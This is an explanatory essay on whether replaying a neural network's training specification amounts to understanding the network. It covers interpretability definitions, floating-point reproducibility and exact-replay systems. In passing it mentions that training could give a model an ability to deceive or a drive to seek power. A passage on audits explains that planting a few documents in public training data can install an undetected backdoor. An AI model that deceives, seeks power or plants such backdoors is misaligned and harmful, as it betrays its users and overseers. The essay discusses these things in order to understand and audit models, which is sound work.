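# Does Knowing Exactly How a Neural Network Was Trained Amount to Understanding It?

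## The claim and where it comes from

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces numbers that people read as a label ("bicycle") or as the next word of a sentence. In between, it mostly multiplies, adds and applies a simple fixed curve, layer after layer. The weights determine what the function computes, so two networks with the same layout can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ. A computer finds the weights through a procedure called training, and anyone who has the code, the data and the starting values can describe every step of it. Researchers disagree about whether such a description amounts to understanding the trained network.

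### How training produces the weights

Training needs a set of examples and a way to score candidate networks on them. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* illustrates both with ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled pictures, where a candidate gets 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. For the training itself, engineers prefer a score that changes smoothly with the weights. This score, called the loss, grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. If the network is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights, a common loss over N examples is the mean squared error, L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the desired output for example i.

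Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, ∇L. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where η is a step size that the engineer picks. Suppose a network has one weight, f(x) = wx, and the only training example has input 2 and desired output 6. The loss is (2w − 6)² and its slope is 8w − 24. If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, w goes to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984, and approaches 3. Real training applies the same rule to millions or billions of weights at once, usually with a small batch of examples per step. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* calls it the big empirical surprise of the previous decade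 that weights found this way also give good outputs for inputs that were never among the examples.

The toy case started from w = 1, which was an arbitrary choice. A real network needs a starting value for every weight, and the values can't all be the same, because two units in a layer that start as exact copies receive the same correction at every step and remain copies. So engineers draw the starting values at random, following a rule called the initialisation, which might specify a bell curve of a certain width for each layer.

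"At random" is a loose description here, because most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to produce results that look haphazard. A tiny generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. The starting number is called the seed, and anyone who uses the same seed gets the same list. Serious generators use more elaborate arithmetic but share this property, and the same generator often also shuffles the order of the examples. Nothing in a training run therefore has to depend on chance. A training specification lists everything that fixes the run: the architecture (the layout of the layers), the code, the data and their order, settings such as η, the initialisation, the seed, and the way the machine does its arithmetic. Running the specification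 again and getting the same weights is called a replay.

Interpretability research exists because looking at the resulting weights doesn't show how a network works. The AI Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, an encyclopedia-style entry, defines interpretability as the ability of people or other outside observers to understand the decision processes and inner workings of AI systems. A prominent branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies how a network performs its task, for example by finding circuits, small groups of parts that do an identifiable job together. In a conversation that Lawfare published, the researcher Josh Batson said that an engineer wrote every line of an ordinary program, so anyone who wonders why it did something can step through the lines, whereas a trained model is closer to something grown. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants to see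 inside models because he worries that training could give a system an ability to deceive people, or an inclination to seek power, without anyone having put it there.

But Batson's contrast is open to an objection, because the training code is ordinary software. Engineers wrote every line of it and can step through it.

### Working through a model by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the standard source in machine learning for the idea that a person understands a model if they can do its calculations themselves. Lipton complained that papers praised "interpretable" models without agreeing on what the word meant, and he distinguished several meanings. One of them is simulatability. In its strictest form, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In the more workable form, a person must be able to work through every calculation from the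 input and the model's parameters to the prediction in "reasonable" time.

Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, though he thought human limits narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large model can take little work to use. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and each decision follows only one path through it, so even an enormous tree can reach a decision in a few steps. Simulatability might therefore require the whole tree to be small, or only the path to be short. He concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

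The other meaning that bears on training is what Lipton called algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the loss and can prove that training ends at a unique solution. Lipton held that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, lacks this transparency. Its methods worked, but nobody understood how or could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem. (He added that people have none of these forms of transparency either.) So the person who did most to define these terms did not regard neural network training as transparent, even with its code available, because he required more than knowledge of each step.

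Later papers kept Lipton's terms but changed some of their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, ranked the terms so that any simulatable model also counts as algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps simulatability close to Lipton's definition, requiring that a human can reasonably inspect the whole model and calculate its output. It limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. However, it applies algorithmic transparency to the model instead of the learning procedure, and defines it as the mathematical process from input to output being fully open. Any network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, since every multiplication can be inspected. People arguing about whether a network is "transparent" can easily misunderstand each other when one side means the training and the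 other means the weights.

### The pen and the blank sheet of paper

Matthew Barnett's *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 2 September 2019, started from Lipton's simulatability and found it too narrow. He reasoned that if a person can work through a model's decisions in reasonable time, the model can't be better at its task than that person with a pencil. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, a method programs use to choose moves in games. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position over thousands of short rounds. Each round follows the tree downwards, favouring moves that have done well so far or that earlier rounds have rarely tried. It adds one new position at the end of the path, plays the game out from there (in the simplest version with random moves), and credits the result to every position along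 the path. The program then plays the move that looks best. A strong program of this kind beats most people, and no one could do its calculations during a game, so it fails Lipton's test even though there is nothing mysterious about how it works.

One commenter objected to the premise, arguing that training might in principle discover a radically simple solution that people had missed, and a person could then follow a superhuman model step by step. The commenter conceded at once that deep learning doesn't work like this. Still, the objection shows that the trouble with tree search is that a person can't follow it in "reasonable time", which has no necessary connection with how well the program plays.

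Barnett distinguished two kinds of simulatability. An algorithm has decision simulatability if a person can step through what it does and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, lose all access to it, and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Tree search meets the second standard because someone who has learned the rounds described above can carry them out, though it might take years. A large neural network does not, because a person who had studied its weight matrices (the tables in which programmers store weights) for several hours would have no idea how to proceed without them.

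Lipton's test gives the reader the model's parameters but limited time, while Barnett's allows unlimited time but takes the parameters away. Barnett's test therefore measures how much of an algorithm a person can hold in their head. For that reason, another commenter said the real distinction was compressibility, because a human with enough time and paper can simulate any program. Barnett agreed that every algorithm can be simulated in that sense but said he meant something more practical. He replied that after an hour with the weights of an image classifier, you would classify images badly unless the network was tiny, whereas after an hour with tree search, you could play a game with it. He accepted that his idea resembled compressibility, and the two went on to discuss whether a formal measure should also count running time.

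Barnett drew the distinction because, he wrote, people concerned with safety care less in the long run about why a system made a particular decision than about whether it is running any "bad cognitive policies". To find out, one might try to extract a readable algorithm that the network implements. Barnett traced this goal to Daniel Filan's "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning", which CHAI, the research centre where Filan worked, announced in June 2018. Barnett thought extracting such an algorithm would be very hard in general, and he spent most of the post on a more modest technique by Mike Wu and colleagues, who penalised a network during training if a short decision tree could not imitate it. A commenter pointed out that the tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90 per cent of cases and asked what the network was doing in the others, and Barnett had no ready answer.

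### The comment about the training data

The claim at issue comes from a commenter who argued that deep neural networks are "basically theory simulatable" after all if you have the training data, because you can describe the training algorithm and the initialisation. The commenter added that the random starting values can be reproduced too, since programs use pseudo-random numbers and a person can learn how to generate them. Instead of memorising the weights, you would learn the training procedure, work out the weights on paper and then use them. A correct replay would match the network every time, while Wu's tree matches it at most nine times in ten.

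Barnett agreed that networks are theory simulatable given the training data, but denied that this mattered. He wrote that it was "just another way of saying that the training procedure is transparent", and added, "We really care about understanding the model, not just the training process."

Elsewhere in the same thread, Barnett had resisted the claim on different grounds. Someone had suggested that a human with unlimited time and paper could train a new network and use that. Barnett answered that it would be a different network unless the human could memorise the initial weights, so the human might be able to simulate the training but not the actual network. When the commenter brought up the random-number generator, Barnett guessed that the seed would be "big and complicated", but programmers routinely set it to a small whole number such as 0 or 42. He made a better point next, which was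 that the human would also have to memorise all the training data and labels, because the test allows only paper. Even MNIST, a small teaching collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, or about 47 million numbers.

These replies lead to different conclusions. If the data count as something to memorise, the network fails the test and the test stands. If the person may keep the data on the desk, the network passes, and Barnett has to say, as he did, that passing isn't enough for what he wanted. The commenter's condition, "if you have access to the training data", allows reference material that the blank sheet of paper was supposed to exclude, and someone who may consult millions of labelled images might ask why they may not consult the weights. A defender of the claim could answer that people can look at a photograph or read a sentence and know what it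 is, which they can't do with a weight, though this leaves open whether that difference carries over to the network.

Another commenter applied the memory requirement to decision trees, the usual example of a clear model. Nobody could operate a large tree from memory either, because nobody would remember all the questions. "I could certainly build a decision tree given data," the commenter wrote, "but I could also build a neural network given data." The commenter thought large trees and neural networks equally uninterpretable, and objected only to people who adopted Barnett's definition but still called trees interpretable. Barnett answered that small trees are interpretable and large ones much less so, which was why Wu and colleagues penalised size. The commenter replied that a hard task such as image classification yields only large trees. Lipton had already taken a similar position, denying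 that a model is interpretable simply because it is a decision tree.

By then Barnett regretted that people were taking the definition so seriously. He said he had never meant it to be precise, and that "practically simulatable" might have been a better name. He had meant to ask, informally, whether you would know what to do to operate the algorithm on paper. This makes his test harder to refute and less able to exclude the training recipe, since someone who has studied gradient descent does know what to do.

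### The argument in premises

The commenter's claim is worth having in a form that doesn't depend on how carefully anyone was writing in 2019:

1. If a person can run an algorithm on paper after studying it, the algorithm is interpretable.
2. A person can study a network's training specification.
3. Running that specification yields exactly this network.
4. So the network is interpretable.

Premise 1 fails if someone can carry out a procedure without a mistake and still lack whatever we want from understanding. Barnett cannot easily make this objection, because his favourite example relies on the premise. The tree that a search program builds for a single move can contain millions of positions that no one will ever read, yet he counted the method as interpretable because a person can know the rule by which the tree grows. Gradient descent is also a rule, one for changing weights. Anyone who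 accepts the first case and rejects the second has to name a relevant difference. Tree search might differ because it needs only the rules of the game while training needs a mass of data, or because its steps concern moves and wins, which players already think about. Otherwise, they have to admit that someone who knows tree search may not understand why the program chose this move either.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "study" means. It is false if the person must memorize the whole specification, or when the specification is incomplete or its owner keeps it secret. If the person can consult a complete copy, the premise is hard to deny for a small network, ignoring how long the calculations would take. Premise 3 is a factual claim about computers, and it would be false if two careful replays of the same specification could produce different weights, for instance because two machines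 round numbers differently.

The conclusion needs more than the premises supply. The training run can be written as a function T that takes the data D and the seed s and returns the weights, θ = T(D, s), with everything else in the specification held fixed. The person with the pen is then running a longer procedure, g(x) = f(x; T(D, s)), which trains first and then classifies. For every input, g gives the same output as the network. Premise 1 makes g interpretable, but it makes f interpretable only if interpretability passes from one procedure to another that gives the same outputs. In general that looks doubtful, since two programs can sort the same list correctly by quite different methods, and someone who has studied one may have no idea how the other works. The defender can answer that g also contains the network, because its last stage is to run f with the weights the person has just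 worked out. That is true, but by that stage the person has written out the same tables of weights that were taken away in Barnett's test.

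## What a complete specification contains and what rerunning it costs

Premise 3, that running a training specification yields exactly this network, is true of some networks and false of others. The same code, data and seed can produce different networks, because computers round nearly every result, so the outcome of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

### Why a seed is not enough

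A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds that to 1.00, adds the other 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real computers mostly store numbers in floating-point formats, which also keep a fixed number of significant digits, so their results for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ too. In single precision, a common format with about seven decimal digits, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct 10⁻⁶ (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DASH*).

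Training consists largely of long sums. Applying a layer's weights to its input means adding up thousands of products, and finding the gradient means adding up contributions from every example in the batch. Engineers run training on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum among many small units. In some of the fastest programs, each unit adds its part to the running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first. Two runs with the same seed can then produce different weights even on the same machine. Making the units add in a fixed order prevents this but leaves some of them idle.

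Chance of this kind may be rarer than people assume. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied finished networks rather than training, using ordinary software on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated calculations agreed to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a program whose units add to a total in the order they finish. Otherwise, results varied because the setup did. For instance, a different batch size led the software to split its sums differently. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' results bit for bit on an ordinary processor, including their inaccuracies. The GPU circuits that calculate exponentials don't always round correctly, so Cankaya recorded their output for every possible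 input in a four-gigabyte table.

If Barnett's person with the pen did the sums more accurately than the chip, they would end up with a different network, so the specification has to include the chip's rounding and the order of its additions.

Other kinds of chip bring other differences, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Many chips can calculate a × b + c either with one instruction that rounds once or with a separate multiplication and addition that each round. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the machine rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, chooses between these methods differently for different chips. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them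 by default. The same seed also gives different lists of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each comes with its own generator.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore separate two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" commonly offered in training software ensures only determinism. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training library PyTorch limits its guarantee to a single release on a single platform.

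In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the training runs still diverged. To fix this, they had the party training the model and the party checking it calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each operation, which was meant to remove most of the disagreement. But if one GPU gets 1.00499 and another 1.00501, rounding to three digits gives 1.00 and 1.01. In such borderline cases, the trainer logged which way it had rounded, and the checker copied the choice. With this log, they exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. However, the log is produced during the original run, so someone with only the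 recipe wouldn't have it.

### A model built for replay

Some developers publish their models' code and data, but anyone who uses them to repeat the training on other hardware gets slightly different weights. Donaghy and colleagues tried to train a model whose weights would come out identical. They work for Gensyn, which sells this technology and so has a commercial interest in persuading people that exact replay is worth paying for. The run depended on Gensyn's library of operations, which their paper calls proprietary, and Srivastava and colleagues list the company among the firms that train models for clients.

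The result, OPEN-1B, is a language model with 1.61 billion weights. It learned from 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Training used seed 42 and took 27.8 days.

Gensyn's library performs every sum in one fixed order on every type of chip and always rounds twice when it calculates a × b + c. Apple's GPUs turn the tiniest numbers into zero, so the library makes all other chips do the same. Ordinary processors divide directly, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit, so the library multiplies by the reciprocal everywhere. It calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so each unit can calculate its own numbers at any time. The toy generator described earlier needs the previous number to produce the next one, so thousands of units working at once would have to coordinate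 the order in which they used it.

The text also has to arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders, the programs that feed examples to the GPUs, distribute them in an order that depends on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues made the order depend only on the seed and the list of files. One random number generator picks which of four sources (web pages, educational web pages, program code, or science and mathematics) supplies the next document. For each source, a second generator shuffles the files, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The seeds for this shuffling combine 42 with a number computed from the source's name. Python's built-in function for turning names into numbers was unsuitable because its results change each time a program starts. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, GPU number r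 takes the windows whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. Adding GPUs therefore changes which GPU reads a window, but not what the window contains.

Fixing the data order makes reruns more alike, even when the arithmetic isn't fixed. *Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that delivers identical batches whether training uses 8, 16, 32 or 64 GPUs. The loss curves for the different numbers of GPUs were almost six times closer together than with a competing loader, but they still didn't coincide.

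No single machine could repeat all of OPEN-1B's training in a reasonable time, so Gensyn designed an audit that goes step by step. It published the model's complete state every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The hash is a short code computed from the data, the weights and everything else in the state, and in practice it changes if a single bit does. An auditor with one computer loads a saved state and calculates the gradient on the text that each GPU read, one GPU at a time, from GPU 0 to GPU 47. The program then adds these gradients in the same order as the cluster did. It sums the eight gradients from each of the six machines one after another, then combines the machines' totals in pairs, and then combines the pairs' totals with each other. It then updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

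If auditors between them confirm all 80,957 steps, they have confirmed the path from the starting weights to the finished network as surely as if one of them had rerun everything. Gensyn's own run offers some evidence that this works, because it had seven segments and the developers could compare hashes for the steps they repeated after each restart. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that Gensyn claims identical results for any number of devices but hasn't reported a replay on a different number.

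A complete audit would establish that the weights came from the published code and data, and that nobody had slipped in other text. This matters because a few added documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't remove biases, but they go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The published collection holds 332 million documents, and reading one every minute, day and night, would take more than 600 years. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in one of the public sources before Gensyn downloaded it, the model would still pass the audit, because the poisoned documents would be part of the declared data.

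All this made training about five times slower. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processed 1.14 million tokens a second and Gensyn's system about 217,000. Computing the hash at every step, as the published run did, lowered that to 169,000, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. The slowdown limited how much text Gensyn could train on, and OPEN-1B scores well below OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens.

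### Finding faults in a run that can be repeated

Before the published run, Gensyn's developers ran into two problems that bear on whether knowing exactly how a network was trained amounts to understanding it. They had written the whole specification and could inspect every operation in it.

In one attempt, the gradient began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens, although the developers had followed published advice on stable training. They traced the problem to attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another. When using 8-bit numbers, their program for working backwards through attention returned a gradient of exactly zero for the queries. An adjustable factor that scales the queries grew steadily to compensate. The developers added a scale factor to the gradient calculation and, as a precaution, removed the adjustable factor.

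The other problem appeared after only about 2,000 steps, when the gradient in the first block of layers rose above 1,000 while the other blocks trained normally. The developers suspected the 8-bit attention program, the restriction of attention to nearby words, the fixed order of addition, the data order and the size of the training steps, but replacing each of these didn't fix the problem. It went away when they replaced the layers that round their weights to 8 bits, or one of 256 evenly spaced levels.

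Under the recipe, gradient descent adjusted the spacing between those levels (the quantizer's "step size") along with the weights. The variant used makes corrections of nearly the same size whether the gradient is large or small, so weak but consistent gradients kept widening the spacing. Once the spacing exceeded the range of the weights, the levels collapsed and rounding errors swamped the weights. The errors fed back into the gradients, which made the rounding worse. The developers now recompute the spacing from the weights at every step, which slows training by about 2 per cent, whereas giving up 8-bit rounding would have slowed it by about 70 per cent. They suspect that nobody had reported the failure because engineers normally use adjustable spacing only for short periods of further training.

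Someone who worked through the original recipe by hand, with no arithmetic errors, would have reproduced the drift on paper. A defender of the claim can reply that the explanation, once found, contains nothing that wasn't already in the specification, so the developers just hadn't studied it for long enough. That is fair, but it concedes that having the specification and being able to run it are different from having studied it successfully. In the meantime, the developers changed one part at a time and watched what happened, as they might have with a machine somebody else had built.

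An exact replay makes such experiments much more informative, because any difference must then come from the change. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool based on this idea at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The tool compares a suspect run with a reference run and reports the first operation at which any bit differs. In one training run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and expert engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping programs without finding the cause. It was a timing error in one program, which corrupted a few numbers on a single GPU when certain rare patterns of tokens appeared. At the step where the runs diverged, their losses differed by 0.00001. The engineers estimated that the tool cut the search to about fifteen minutes. People still have to work out what caused the first difference, but the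 tool had helped them do so in 20 production failures.

OpGuard also found 21 machines that silently produced wrong numbers despite passing their manufacturers' health checks. This creates a different problem for premise 3. A specification lists what the machines should calculate, so if a faulty chip took part in the original run, a flawless replay will produce a network other than the one people are using.

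### Replay at lower cost

Gensyn's fivefold slowdown is no longer typical. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice. The main slowdown comes from the backward calculation for attention, where making GPU units add in turn cuts speed by up to 37.9 per cent. They made this calculation up to 1.28 times faster, while keeping the order fixed, by changing which unit works on what and when. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic programs for the entire training process "with minimal performance overhead". For certain sums, DeepSeek's engineers gave each unit of the chip a separate place to collect its part, then added the parts in a fixed order. They wanted determinism mainly for debugging, such as finding out why the loss had suddenly jumped.

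Those systems fix an order of addition, which isn't enough when chips from different manufacturers round differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem by making the order irrelevant. In the example with three digits, a computer that kept every digit until the end would get 1.008 in any order and round once, to 1.01. Exact addition is usually slow because the numbers vary widely in size. But they trained with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the exact sum fits into the space the chip already provides in more than 99 per cent of cases on one dataset. Their program, CertiSum, checks whether the sum fits and, if it doesn't, recalculates it exactly.

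They tested this by continuing to train an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips. With CertiSum, the weights came out identical to the last bit. With the manufacturers' usual programs, the losses differed from the first step onwards, typically by about 1 per cent and at worst by 20 per cent. For larger inputs, each step with CertiSum took between 12 and 60 per cent longer than in inexact 4-bit training. The test was short compared with OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, but the guarantee comes from a proof about each step, so it doesn't weaken over a longer run. CertiSum would also make the work easier for the person with the pen, who could do these sums correctly instead of copying how a particular chip does them.

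So premise 3 holds where developers have planned for it, which is becoming more practical. It fails for a network whose training added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Nobody recorded that order, so even the owner can't repeat the run exactly.

### What reinforcement learning adds

So far, the training data has been a fixed collection of text. Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model now produces its own training data, so a specification has to include whatever affects the answers and scores: the prompts or simulated environments, the sampler (the program that generates the answers) and the grader. If the grader is itself a language model, the specification must also include its weights and arithmetic.

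A simple version of the training rule is θ_new = θ_old + μ R(a) ∇ log π(a; θ_old), where a is an answer the model generated, R(a) is its score, π is the probability the model gives that answer, and μ sets the size of the step. The rule assumes that the same probabilities are used to generate the answer and to calculate the gradient. In practice, engineers use one program for generating and another for training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that the two programs can give noticeably different probabilities for the same weights, which can destabilise training.

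One reason is that the two programs often spread each layer over different numbers of GPUs. Changing only the number of GPUs moved one model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues made the sampler and the trainer agree exactly by having both add numbers in the order set by one fixed tree. Eight partial sums, for example, always combine as ((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8)). Two GPUs can each take half, or four GPUs can each take a pair, without changing the additions.

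A model's output can also depend on the batch size, the number of requests the sampler handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab investigated models that gave varying answers even when set to choose the most likely token every time. The main cause was that the batch size changed with how busy the server was. With replacement programs whose results don't depend on batch size, a model gave bit-identical output in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5 per cent. *Detent* (2026), which aims to get the same property at close to normal speed, lists four systems that make the sampler and the trainer match bit for bit.

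vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, an open-source demonstration, used such methods to train a small model on school mathematics problems. With matching arithmetic, the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher score, though the run was 2.4 times slower. Even for a tiny model, repeating a run exactly takes more than setting a seed. Under the instructions in vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the user has to uninstall one attention library, switch on deterministic settings in two programs, and set three more variables, one of which fixes how the GPUs pass sums to each other.

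In the vLLM demonstration, sampling and training took turns on one machine, which its developers say is uncommon in large runs. If the sampler keeps generating answers while the trainer updates the weights, timing determines which version of the weights produced each answer, and an exact replay needs a record of that. An environment with live websites would also require a copy of every page the model received, at which point much of the specification is a record of what happened during training.

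### The same work by hand

Barnett set no time limit for his person, but we can estimate from OPEN-1B's figures how long they would need. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations for N weights. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights, so each token takes about 3.2 billion operations. Even with the trained weights already available, a person who did one operation every second without sleeping would need about a century to produce a single token.

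Rebuilding the weights takes far longer. For each training token, the forward calculation again takes about 2N operations, and working backwards to find the gradient takes about twice as many, so training on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. With D = 400 billion, the total is about 3.9 × 10²¹. At one operation per second, that would take 1.2 × 10¹⁴ years, nearly 9,000 times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive divided the work perfectly and never slept, they would finish in about 15,000 years. To produce the first token, someone who starts from the recipe does about 6ND/2N = 3D, or 1.2 trillion, times as much work as someone who starts from the weights.

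None of this counts against the claim if time is no object. But for any network of practical interest, "a person can run it" means only that a person can consult the rules, since no one will ever finish running it. A very small network, with 100 weights and 1,000 training examples, needs about 600,000 operations, which a determined person could finish in a week of nonstop arithmetic, or about a month of eight-hour working days. That person would have fully met Barnett's standard, and one could then ask them what the network does.

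## What counts as understanding a system whose rules are known

The one-weight network, trained on a single example to turn 2 into 6, shows what such a person might and might not learn. Someone can replay its training on paper in minutes, writing down a few values of w and ending up with the network. Someone who first does a little algebra will notice that the slope, 8w − 24, is eight times the difference between w and 3, so each step multiplies that difference by 1 − 8η. They can then tell that w will approach 3 wherever it starts, and that the finished network will triple its input. They also know that w would have approached 4 if the desired output had been 8, and that a step size above 0.25 would have driven w further from 3 at every step. The person who only replayed the training had the same specification but could finish without knowing any of this.

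### Five tests

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but many of their proposals include some ability. The feeling of having understood doesn't count; Beisbart sets it aside in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* because people have had that feeling about explanations that explained very little. Five abilities matter for trained networks: rebuilding the network, anticipating its behaviour, compressing it into a shorter description, answering what-if questions about it, and showing its mechanism.

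The ability to rebuild a system is the easiest criterion to check. The physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard bore the words "What I cannot create, I do not understand" when he died, and failing to build something often does expose a gap in what we thought we knew. Replaying the training passes this test because it reproduces the network. But copying the file of weights also produces the network, and nobody would call that understanding. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, finds the same flaw in defining interpretability as the degree to which a human can consistently predict a model's result. If the human may use a tool, the tool could be an identical copy of the network, and every network would count as perfectly interpretable.

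One test of understanding is whether someone can anticipate a system's behaviour without exact calculation, which rules out merely copying the system. The idea comes from de Regt and Dieks (2003). *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* connects understanding with intelligible theories. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculations. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see, without calculating any collisions, that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt and Dieks accept that whether a theory meets the criterion depends on who uses it and when. To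 meet it for a network, a person would have to look at the specification and say roughly how training will go, or what mistakes the finished network will make, without running anything.

A third ability is compression. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates it with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few strays, it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The description can also be inexact. "Bars with 25 per cent noise" doesn't record which dots are wrong, but that may not matter. Compression is good evidence of understanding because shortening a description requires finding some regularity. For a network, the description would have to be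 much shorter than the list of weights and still capture most of what the network does. The training recipe is an obvious candidate.

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should let people say how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. A falling barometer lets you predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. Beisbart describes a related proposal by Alison Hills, in which someone who understands why q makes p true can also work out what would follow if q were slightly different. The owner of a network might want to know how it would behave if certain documents had been missing from its training. With a training specification, the owner can answer such questions by rerunning the training for each change. But Scorzato notes that having everything that determines a model's output doesn't guarantee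 the answers, because working out the effect of every possible change could take unlimited computing power.

People who ask for the mechanism want to know what the parts do and how they work together to produce the result. A watchmaker who knows what each wheel is for can repair a watch and tell when a repair won't work. Explaining a network's mechanism means describing the algorithm it carries out in terms of its parts.

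Scorzato thinks interpreting a model shouldn't require following the whole path from input to output. Physicists often accept predictions from millions of computer operations that no expert follows, because a few equations determine all of those operations. In his view, interpreting a model means knowing the assumptions that determine its output. He denies that deep networks meet this standard, even when their training is fully specified, because researchers haven't found a few simple rules that lead to the same network whatever the other details. He therefore counts every initial weight as an assumption, which makes the list enormous.

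The initialisation and the seed fix all of a network's weights in a few lines, so a defender could argue that knowing how the network was trained is enough to understand it. However, a physicist can usually change a simulation's seed without changing the conclusion. If changing a network's seed changes what the network does, the seed is only a short way of writing down many details that matter.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, most of us predict our friends' behaviour fairly well without knowing any neuroscience. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives an example from mathematics, where researchers trained a network to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from their geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers then measured how strongly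 each geometric quantity affected the network's error, found that three quantities mattered most, and used them to formulate a conjecture. They had answered some what-if questions without finding the mechanism. Duede argues that they didn't need to find it, because the conjecture had to be justified by a proof rather than by the network's predictions.

### What someone who knows all the physics could miss

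The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, has no hidden workings. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, which all update together in steps. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully can predict every later state of the grid. The rule includes nothing about movement, yet one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can say at once where a glider will be after 4,000 steps, provided nothing gets in its way, while someone who knows only the rule has to work out all 4,000 grids.

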